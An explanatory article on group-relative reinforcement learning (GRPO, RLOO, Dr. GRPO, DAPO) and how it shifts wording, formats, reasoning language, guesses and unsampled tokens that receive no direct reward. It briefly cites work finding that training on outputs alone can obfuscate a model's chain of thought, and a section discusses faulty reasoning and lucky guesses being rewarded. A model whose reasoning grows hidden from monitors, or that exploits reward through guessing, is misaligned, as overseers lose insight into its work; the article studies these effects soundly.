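# How group-relative reinforcement learning changes outputs that receive no direct reward

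## What does group-relative training do with a set of scored answers?

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Developers use these methods mostly for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

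If a checker compares only the final number in a solution with the right one, training on its scores can still change how the model words its working, how likely it is to give answers it could have written but didn't, and how it replies to unrelated questions. Spillover is a change in the probability of outputs that received no direct reward. Direct reward is reward that depends on the output itself.

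### Tokens, policies and gradient steps

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the context, which is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until it draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns probabilities to tokens in each context is called a policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training, and a group is the set of rollouts for one prompt.

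The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Real rollouts have hundreds or thousands of tokens, which makes the product extremely small, so training code uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three tokens, that sum is −0.693 − 1.609 − 0.105 = −2.407, which is the logarithm of 0.09 up to rounding. A log-probability is never above zero, and rollouts with log-probabilities closer to zero are more likely.

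What the policy does depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Take one token in one context. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the token's log-probability rises as that weight increases, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step shifts every weight a little in proportion to its rate, and the token becomes slightly more likely in that context. A step the opposite way makes it less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the shape that all methods of this kind share, here in slightly simplified symbols:

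$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{context})$$

θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, ∇ log π for the gradient, and A for a number that expresses how good the outcome was. A positive A makes the token more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and a doubled A doubles the step. The steps are small: the learning rate, the factor that scales them, was one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*. But the network has only one set of weights for all contexts. A step on behalf of one token also alters the probabilities of others, including tokens in texts that had nothing to do with the reward.

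### The GRPO objective, part by part

The methods differ mainly in where they get A. Before GRPO the usual choice for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each point in an answer. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* did away with it and used the average reward of the group as the baseline. For a prompt with G rollouts o₁ to o_G, training adjusts the weights so as to increase this quantity, averaged over prompts:

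$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i)-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,L_i}$$

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}\qquad\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid \text{context})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid \text{context})}$$

One sum runs over the G rollouts in the group, and the other runs over the Lᵢ tokens in rollout i. Dividing by G and Lᵢ turns both sums into averages. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question.

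The advantage Aᵢ is the rollout's reward rᵢ minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is indexed by rollout (i) but not by token (t), so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whatever that token contributed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward, but tokens within a step still share the same value.

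The probability ratio ρ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the rollout was sampled. The two can differ because sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and the policy drifts away from the version that generated them.

Clipping limits that drift. In the formula, c equals the ratio ρ when ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.2, which *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives as the usual default. A token with a positive advantage gets an upward push until its probability has grown by 20 per cent since sampling. Beyond that point the expression is constant, so the token's own contribution to the gradient is zero. A token with a negative advantage gets a downward push until its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The minimum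 in the formula makes the rule one-sided, so a token with a positive advantage that has become 30 per cent less likely still gets its upward push. Clipping limits only the token's own contribution, and gradient steps for other tokens can still move its probability past the limit.

Lambert points out that every ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping has no effect at that step. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update per round of sampling, so clipping should have had no effect in that run, while *DAPO* reports sixteen updates per round.

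The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For each sampled token, DeepSeek estimated it as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree, 0.19 if the policy has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 if it has halved it. This estimate is then multiplied by β, which was 0.04. The term does not depend on the reward, so it applies to good and bad rollouts alike.

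### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Take a mathematics question, eight rollouts, and a checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Two rollouts are correct and six are wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation has a simple form, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out: the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. That gives √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. (Code that uses the sample formula, with seven in the denominator in place of eight, gets 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages. The signs stay the same.)

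Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.732, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.577. The two correct rollouts total +3.464 and the six wrong ones total −3.464, so the advantages sum to zero, as deviations from an average always do.

Training therefore pushes down an answer with a reward of zero whenever at least one other answer in the group scored higher, because the baseline is the group's average. A zero reward would have no effect in a method that multiplied each gradient by the raw reward. The absolute scores hardly matter. *DAPO* scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so two correct answers out of eight give a mean of −0.5, a standard deviation of 0.866 and the same advantages as before, +1.732 and −0.577. An answer with partial credit of 0.5 is likewise pushed down if the group's average is 0.6.

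How hard the push is depends on the company an answer keeps:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.646 | −0.378 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.732 | −0.577 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.000 | −1.000 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.378 | −2.646 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

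A wrong answer that scores zero gets an advantage of zero when the other seven answers in its group are also wrong, and −2.646 when the other seven are correct.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

The top and bottom rows of the table are zero-variance groups. When all rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, put the constant under the square root. Either way, the advantages are zero and the group supplies no reward gradient. If the objective has a KL penalty, the penalty still acts on the group's tokens.

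Such groups are common at both ends of the difficulty range. A policy that solves a question 25 per cent of the time gets all eight answers wrong in about one group out of ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). If it solves the question 2 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups are all wrong, and the update can use only the groups that contain a success. Sampling 64 answers instead of eight lowers the share of all-wrong groups to 27 per cent. On easy questions the problem grows during training, and *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising.

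*DAPO*'s remedy is to discard prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and to keep sampling until the batch is full. Adding this "dynamic sampling" as the last of several cumulative changes raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. The eight-point gain therefore measures the effect of filtering on a recipe that already included the other changes. Mroueh and colleagues warn that filtering out small groups biases the estimate, because eight equal scores do not prove that the policy always succeeds or always fails on that prompt.

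### The variants, and which of them are in use

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a relative of GRPO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) took the method from earlier work and applied it to language models. In the example, a correct rollout has one correct answer among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. A wrong rollout has two, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and it uses no probability ratio or clipping.

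In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by answer length because both bias the update. The advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying these by 8/7 gives RLOO's advantages, and for any group size G the factor is G/(G − 1). Liu, Chen and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only on texts similar to those it was trained on.

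*DAPO* keeps the standard deviation but changes most of the rest. Besides filtering out zero-variance groups, it drops the KL penalty, penalises overlong answers, and averages over all tokens in the group so that long answers weigh more. It also sets unequal clipping limits, 0.2 downward and 0.28 upward, to give unlikely tokens more room to rise. With an upward limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the push, while a token at 0.9 is never clipped because it would have to exceed 1.08.

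*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes each variant as GRPO with one or two terms changed. That is accurate for Dr. GRPO, but DAPO changes more than two. Two newer methods keep the group-relative advantage and change only the ratio. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so that no token loses its gradient. Lambert notes that both came from organisations training very large models, where ratios for single tokens are unstable.

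Recent papers use most of these variants, often in combination. Mroueh and colleagues write that the open-source community adopted GRPO as "a method of choice", and Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, call GRPO and its variants widely adopted. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the standard deviation and omits the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does the same and adds DAPO's higher upper limit. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO, while *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses GRPO with outcome-only rewards as its baseline. The label "GRPO" on a recent experiment therefore doesn't reliably indicate the exact update, especially whether it included a KL penalty. Nearly all of this evidence concerns open models. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*,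 claims only that GRPO is the most common choice for training open models to reason, and none of these works establishes what the large closed laboratories use.

### Four ways for an output to lack direct reward

The six wrong rollouts in the example received direct reward, because their scores of zero depended on their answers and made those answers less likely. An output lacks direct reward when no score depends on it. This can happen in four ways, which differ in how the update reaches the output.

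Some parts of a scored answer have no effect on its score. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the reward is 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise, so layout, connecting words and passing remarks do not change the reward as long as the result stays the same. GRPO still multiplies the gradient of each of these tokens by the rollout's advantage. A "let me see" in a correct rollout gets the same advantage, +1.732, as the digits of the answer. Each of these tokens has its own term in the objective but does not influence the reward used in that term.

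Tokens and answers that the model never sampled have no reward term. Eight rollouts are a tiny fraction of what the policy could have written, and each position in them contains only one token from the vocabulary. Training still affects the unsampled tokens, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. When the sampled token's probability rises, the combined probability of the other tokens in that context falls by the same amount. The reward does not determine how that decrease is divided among them.

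A behaviour can also earn reward on some prompts and not on others. Suppose the scorer rewards brevity when the prompt asks for it and checks answers to all other prompts only for correctness. The scores on those other prompts still affect the weights, but they don't depend on length. If the answers to those prompts get shorter anyway, one possible cause is the updates from the prompts that asked for brevity. In the extreme case, prompts with zero-variance groups produce no reward gradient, but the policy's answers to them can still change whenever something else updates the weights.

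Group-relative training can also change performance on tasks that never occurred in the training, which are the furthest removed from the score. *DeepSeekMath* gives an example. DeepSeek ran GRPO only on questions related to two English-language benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and left out other questions to see how the training would affect benchmarks with no training data in this phase. Accuracy also rose on two Chinese benchmarks, from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH and from 73.2 to 79.6 per cent on MGSM-zh. The developers welcomed this gain, and mathematics in Chinese is closely related to mathematics in English, but the training objective does not limit the effect to closely related tasks or to welcome changes.

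## Why do incidental words and styles inside a scored answer change?

A phrase such as "let me see" gets the same advantage as the rest of the answer it appears in. Whether training makes the phrase more common depends on how many other answers in the group also contain it and how those answers scored.

### One advantage for the whole rollout

A checker can score an answer only once it is complete. By then the policy may have produced thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a single score does not show which of them mattered. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the outcome may depend on a few decisions, while most tokens are routine continuations.

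Crediting text that comes before the graded part makes sense because the policy generates the final result from everything it has already written. A solution that sets up the right equation is more likely to end in the right number, so making that equation more likely can produce more right numbers. But GRPO doesn't distinguish the equation from the "let me see" in front of it. Training on final outputs alone can therefore also change the unscored reasoning before them, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found.

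Tokens that receive equal credit can change by different amounts. He and colleagues derive the push on the logit of a sampled token (its raw score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities) as A(1 − π), where A is the advantage and π is the token's probability. In a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.732, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.017, and a token with a probability of 0.3 gets 1.212. A comma that was almost certain to come next therefore barely changes, while a choice between "so" and "therefore" can change a lot if the policy gave them similar probabilities.

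### The covariance rule

Suppose the policy opens its answer to some question with "let me see" with probability q, and in some other way the rest of the time. For simplicity, treat the phrase as one token. Let z be the policy's preference for the phrase, measured as its logit minus that of the alternative, and let mᵢ be 1 if rollout i contains the phrase and 0 if it does not. The log-probability of what the policy did changes with z at the rate 1 − q if it used the phrase and −q if it didn't. Both cases equal mᵢ − q. Multiplying by the advantages and adding up over the group gives the total push on the phrase:

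$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(m_i-q)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i m_i-q\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i m_i$$

The term with q disappears because the advantages in a group sum to zero. For the same reason, subtracting the group's average m̄ from every mᵢ changes nothing:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(m_i-\bar m)$$

This is the group size times the covariance between the advantage and the presence of the phrase. Cheng and colleagues derive the same expression for any text feature that corresponds to a direction in the gradient.

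If the rewards are 0 and 1, the sum has a form that is easier to read. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, f₊ the share of correct answers that contain the phrase, and f₋ the share of wrong answers that contain it. Then

$$S=G\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(f_+-f_-)$$

Training makes a phrase more likely if it appears in a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, and less likely if it appears in a smaller share, however rare or common it is overall. A phrase in all eight answers gets no net push because its share is the same in both groups. A phrase in 80 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones becomes less likely, even though most correct answers contain it.

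Group-relative reinforcement learning compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, which removes one source of false credit. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a phrase just because the policy uses it mostly on easy questions, where answers score well.

### An irrelevant habit in four of eight answers

In the group of eight from the previous section, two answers are correct, each with an advantage of +1.732, and six are wrong, each with −0.577. The factor in front of the bracket is 8 × 0.433 = 3.464. Suppose four of the eight contain "let me see", and the phrase doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. The two correct answers are then equally likely to be any of the 28 possible pairs. Both answers contain the phrase in six of those pairs, exactly one does in sixteen, and neither does in six.

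| Correct answers with the phrase | Wrong answers with the phrase | Share of groups | Push on the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | 21% | +2.31 |
| 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 57% | 0 |
| 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 21% | −2.31 |

The average push is zero, but 43 per cent of such groups push the phrase up or down by 2.31. That is large for an effect of pure chance, since the strongest push this group can give is 3.46, to a feature that appears in both correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

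Over many groups the chance pushes partly offset one another. Each has a standard deviation of 1.51, and if the pushes are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of groups. If the phrase stayed in about half of all answers, a typical total would be around 15 in either direction after 100 groups and around 48 after 1,000. By contrast, a feature with a real but weak link to correctness, appearing in 55 per cent of correct answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones, gets an average push of 0.346 per group, which adds up to 35 after 100 groups and 346 after 1,000. Long training therefore favours features that are even slightly more common in correct answers, while in short runs or on few prompts chance can matter as much as such a link.

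Chance changes also tend to persist. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective pulls an irrelevant phrase back to its original frequency, so the next group is sampled from a model that still has the changed frequency.

### Why shared features do not cancel exactly

The derivation assumed that the choice occurs in the same context in every answer and that all terms carry equal weight, but neither is true in real training.

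Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose all eight answers contain the same phrase once, and the two correct answers are 200 tokens long while the six wrong ones are 400. The correct answers together contribute 3.464/200 = 0.0173 and the wrong ones −3.464/400 = −0.0087. The wrong answers cancel half of the correct answers' contribution, so the phrase becomes more likely only because the correct answers were shorter. Dr. GRPO and DAPO don't divide by each rollout's length, so they avoid this effect, but both still count a phrase every time it occurs in an answer.

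Later in an answer, the same phrase also follows different text in different rollouts. If the policy gave it a probability of 0.5 in each of the two correct answers and 0.9 in each of the six wrong ones, the factor 1 − π would make the upward pushes total 1.73 and the downward pushes 0.35. These pushes act in different contexts, so how much they offset each other depends on how strongly the shared weights link those contexts.

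Incidental wording can also change because of how the training code applies the update. If the code spreads one group's rollouts over several gradient steps, the early steps change the weights before the opposing terms are applied. Cheng and colleagues got better results by keeping each question's rollouts together. Clipping can remove a token's contribution in one answer but leave it in another. A KL penalty, if used, also acts on phrases that every answer shares.

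All these unintended changes are small compared with those that occur when training has no opposing terms. When Cheng and colleagues trained on correct rollouts only, template and formatting tokens dominated the increase in probability.

### A name that had no effect on the reward

Building in a correlation by hand makes it easier to see the rule at work on a feature that the reward ignores. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two patterns of answering multiple-choice questions. In one, the model opens with "I am Alice", answers correctly on prompts labelled A and refuses on prompts labelled B. In the other, it opens with "I am Bob", refuses on prompts labelled A and answers correctly on prompts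 labelled B. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Across five random seeds, the share of answers that opened with "I am Alice" rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. Accuracy on A prompts rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent, so most of the gain came from a shift between two existing patterns. In a variant, the two patterns differed in reasoning language, English or Chinese, instead of name. The same shift occurred, although the reward did not depend on language.

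The name is slightly less incidental than "let me see", because the model writes it first and the rest of the answer depends on it. But a correct answer would have earned the same reward under any name. The update favors "Alice" because answers containing it scored better.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified policy that chooses among fixed patterns of answering. Pattern i has share wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and R̄ is the average reward over all patterns. Under plain gradient ascent on expected reward, the logit of each pattern changes at the rate

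$$\dot\eta_i=w_i(r_i-\bar R)$$

Patterns that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among patterns that earn the same reward, the one that started out more common becomes even more common relative to the others. Suppose 40 per cent of answers are correct and use one wording, 20 per cent are correct and use another, and 40 per cent are wrong. The average reward is 0.6. The logit of the first wording rises at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and that of the second at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the ratio between the two wordings grows even though they earn the same reward.

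Here a single choice determines both wording and content, and a more common pattern gets more of the samples that push it up. In the "let me see" example, the policy chose the phrase separately from the content, so the average push was zero. The result also depends on the optimiser. Under natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, both shares would grow by the same percentage, so their ratio would stay constant.

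### Convergence on one answer format

Names planted by fine-tuning are artificial. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied formats that models had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. It included general mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. In TinyGSM, every solution is a Python function with the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

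The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on grade-school problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. No format earned a bonus, but almost all answers soon used a single format, usually within the first pass through the training questions. One 150-million-parameter model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62 per cent of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28 per cent, but it converged on TinyGSM during training.

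The covariance rule explains how a minority format can win. With invented accuracies of 40 per cent for TinyGSM answers (28 per cent of the total), 20 per cent for OpenMathInstruct1 answers (62 per cent) and zero for the rest, the average reward is 0.236. The push on TinyGSM is 0.28 × (0.4 − 0.236) = +0.046, and the push on the more common OpenMathInstruct1 format is 0.62 × (0.2 − 0.236) = −0.022. In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the winning format had the highest accuracy at the start.

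In some runs, however, the more accurate format did not take over. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the initial shares stayed similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet training converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. The billion-parameter model moved to prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. A format's initial average accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether training converges on it. The rule applies again at each update, and each format's accuracy changes during training. The rule also compares answers to the same question, so a format can be more accurate on average but score lower on the questions where both formats occur and the scores differ. Zhao and colleagues call the run in which accuracy fell a failure mode of reinforcement learning,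 but their data do not identify its cause.

Most of their main results come from PPO, the older method with a value model. They repeated the experiments using GRPO with eight samples per question, and the answers again converged on one format, including the worse one after the pretraining data changed. GRPO was less stable. In one run, prose seemed about to become the dominant format before the answers switched to the TinyGSM format, and accuracy dropped during the switch and then recovered.

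The clearest incidental feature in these experiments is the choice between single and double quotation marks around a docstring, a descriptive note inside a Python function. TinyGSM solutions repeat the question in a docstring, and the choice of marks doesn't affect what the code computes. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM began with a mixture of both and settled on single marks during PPO training. Zhao and colleagues report near-identical trends for GRPO. The shift could have come from chance, from the advantage of a more common pattern over an equally good one, or from a tendency of the more reliable solutions in the pretraining data to use single marks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

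### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of this kind is R1-Zero, a much larger model described in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning on human examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers sampled per question. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Neither part depended on the reasoning's content or language.

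As accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, the model's reasoning grew much longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model re-examined its steps. Some answers mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which made them hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretraining data, which contained several languages but mostly English and Chinese.

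The policy could mix languages because of its pretraining, and the reward did not discourage mixing. Training could have increased the mixing beyond chance only if mixed answers were correct more often than other answers to the same question, or if the leaks described above favoured them. "Wait" is easier to explain because it often introduces a check, which can catch an error.

When DeepSeek later trained R1, the model it released for general use, it added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This turned an incidental feature into a directly rewarded one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, such a term can have a large effect even when the differences are small. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, seven are entirely in English, and one contains 20 per cent Chinese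 words. If only correctness were rewarded, every advantage would be zero. With the extra term, the seven English answers each get a reward of 2.0 and an advantage of +0.378, while the eighth gets a reward of 1.8 and an advantage of −2.646. The eighth answer would get the same advantage if it were wrong and the other seven right.

The consistency reward made the reasoning more readable and slightly lowered performance. The drop in performance fits the idea that mixing helps a little but doesn't prove it, because any additional reward diverts part of the update from correctness.

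Later work gives the idea some support. *LANG* (2026) reports that training methods without explicit language constraints improved accuracy but reduced language consistency, as we would expect if correct answers were more often in the wrong language. Prompting Qwen2.5-3B to keep to the language of the question raised its consistency on one benchmark from 23 to 85 per cent but lowered its accuracy by 11 per cent. *x1* (2026) studied a model that learns to choose its reasoning language, and compared answers in which language mixing had increased with answers in which it had decreased. The net benefit was higher when mixing had increased, at 0.85 against 0.11 per cent on a multilingual version of AIME and 0.26 against 0.21 per cent on easier problems. These differences are small, and the correlation does not show that mixing caused the benefit.

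Language drift has persisted since R1. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models stick to the requested language less as tasks get harder, while the non-reasoning models tested stayed fairly stable. At the highest difficulty, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs gave its final answer in the requested language less than 90 per cent of the time in six of eight languages, even when it could reason in any language. That model learned by imitation, so its drift is at most an indirect effect of reinforcement learning.

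Developers now often make the reward depend on the answer's language. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, gives any answer to an English prompt that contains non-English tokens a reward 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. This penalty also changes the advantages of the other answers in the group. Suppose seven English answers score between 0 and 3 in steps of 0.5, and an eighth, mixed-language answer gets −10. Under standard GRPO, the worst English answer then has an advantage of −0.02, compared with −1.5 if the mixed answer were not in the group. The mixed answer thus almost cancels the downward push on the weakest English answer, including its faulty reasoning.

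A language reward also covers only what its detector measures. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined an earlier method, M-Thinker, which uses off-the-shelf software to make a yes-or-no decision about the language of a whole response. When this was combined with a judge model's reward for reasoning quality, the responses contained enough words in the target language to pass the detector, but much of the reasoning was still in English and Chinese. *LANG* got further by giving the policy hints in the target language alongside a consistency reward. It reports near-perfect consistency and a higher rate of answers that are both correct and in the right language, so the trade-off with accuracy may not be fixed.

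### Correct guesses

When bad reasoning leads to a correct answer, it gets a positive advantage. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a guess and a sound derivation receive the same advantage if both end in the right answer, and that this advantage is largest when success is rare. With one correct answer out of 16, it is √15 ≈ 3.87. Similarly, when a model searches the web before answering and only the final answer is scored, redundant searches in a successful attempt get the same credit as useful ones.

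The covariance rule supports a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO steers the policy towards guessing. Suppose a policy solves a four-option question by sound reasoning 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a letter at random. It is right in 10 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5 per cent of cases, and 69 per cent of its correct answers are guesses, but so are all of its wrong answers. Guessing is therefore less common among the correct answers than among the wrong ones, so GRPO pushes it down on average.

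Individual updates can reinforce faulty reasoning. If none of the eight answers in a group contains sound reasoning, random guessing on a four-option question still gives two correct answers on average, as in the table above. Everything in those two answers, including the faulty steps, gets an advantage of +1.732. These effects average out only over many groups, and updates can't reinforce a sound derivation until the policy samples one.

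How often this happens depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Wang and colleagues classified the answers in a standard training set of about 7,500 mathematics problems and found that 56 per cent have a guessable form, such as a small whole number. But their threshold is low: a form counts as guessable if a random answer of that form is right at least 0.5 per cent of the time. In the largest class, whole numbers between −10 and 10, a random answer is right 4.8 per cent of the time. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7 per cent of the time. They also report a 20.6 per cent success rate for picking at random among the ten most common answers, but that must be the share of problems whose answer is among those ten. A random pick would be right about 2 per cent of the time. The problem is much bigger on multiple-choice tests. For an untrained model with half a billion parameters, they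 estimate that guesses make up 53 per cent of correct answers on AQuA, which has five options per question, and 23 to 30 per cent on two tests with four options.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and spreads an equal total of negative advantage over the wrong ones. With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −0.333, which are GRPO's values multiplied by 0.577. Within any group, the two methods differ only by such a factor, so SignBalance treats guesses and derivations there exactly as GRPO does. The factor depends on the share of correct answers, so SignBalance changes how much each group counts. A group with one correct answer out of 16 counts about a quarter as much as under GRPO, and a group with 15 counts almost four times as much.

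This reweighting raised the small model's average over eight benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6. Accuracy rose by about six points on AQuA but fell by three points on MATH-500, where guessing hardly helps. DAPO reached 36.3 in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its average on these same benchmarks, which makes small differences hard to interpret. They did not measure whether the reasoning itself improved.

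Wang and colleagues show two problems on which the GRPO-trained model derived the right result and then chose the wrong letter. In one, it correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 below 54,321 is 18,107, which was option C, but answered B. They suspect that the model learned to guess letters as a shortcut because training reinforced the guesses that were right. But the training problems mostly ask for a number or an expression, and only 46 of the 7,399 that they could classify had answers chosen from a short list of options. Correct guesses can therefore have earned very little of the reward, and a model of this size may well have confused letters before training began.

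## What happens to tokens and answers that were never sampled?

The phrases, formats and guesses described so far all appeared in at least one sampled answer, so the update contained a term for them. Unsampled tokens and answers have no such term, but training still changes their probabilities by amounts that follow from the softmax function.

### How one sampled token moves every logit

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. If the policy sampled token k, and z stands for the logits, the log-probability of k is

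$$\log\pi_k=z_k-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Raising the logit of k increases the first term at the rate 1 and the second at the rate π_k, so the log-probability rises at the rate 1 − π_k. Raising the logit of any other token v affects only the second term, and lowers the log-probability of k at the rate π_v. A gradient step multiplies these rates by the advantage A and a step size η:

$$\Delta z_k=\eta A(1-\pi_k)\qquad\qquad \Delta z_v=-\eta A\,\pi_v\quad(v\neq k)$$

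The first expression is the change in a sampled token's logit from the previous section. The second is the change in the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary. These logits fall after a success and rise after a failure, and in both cases the logits of more likely tokens change most.

If several rollouts reach the same context, their pushes add up:

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,(S_v-\pi_v T)$$

S_v is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain token v at this point, and T is the sum of the advantages of all rollouts that reached this point. If no rollout contains v here, S_v is zero and only the term −ηπ_vT remains.

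The examples below use a policy that chooses among four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. They let each logit move freely, whereas a real network can move logits only by changing weights that all contexts share. The step size is 1, far larger than in real training, but small steps change these probabilities in the same directions.

### Four rollouts at the same position

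Suppose four rollouts reach this context and continue with A, A, B and C. Only the first ends in a correct answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The logit of A rises by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and those of B and C fall by 0.25 each. The advantages sum to zero, so T is zero and the logit of D does not change.

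The probability of D nevertheless falls from 0.050 to 0.041, because the boost to A increases the softmax total by 22 per cent while D's contribution to that total stays the same.

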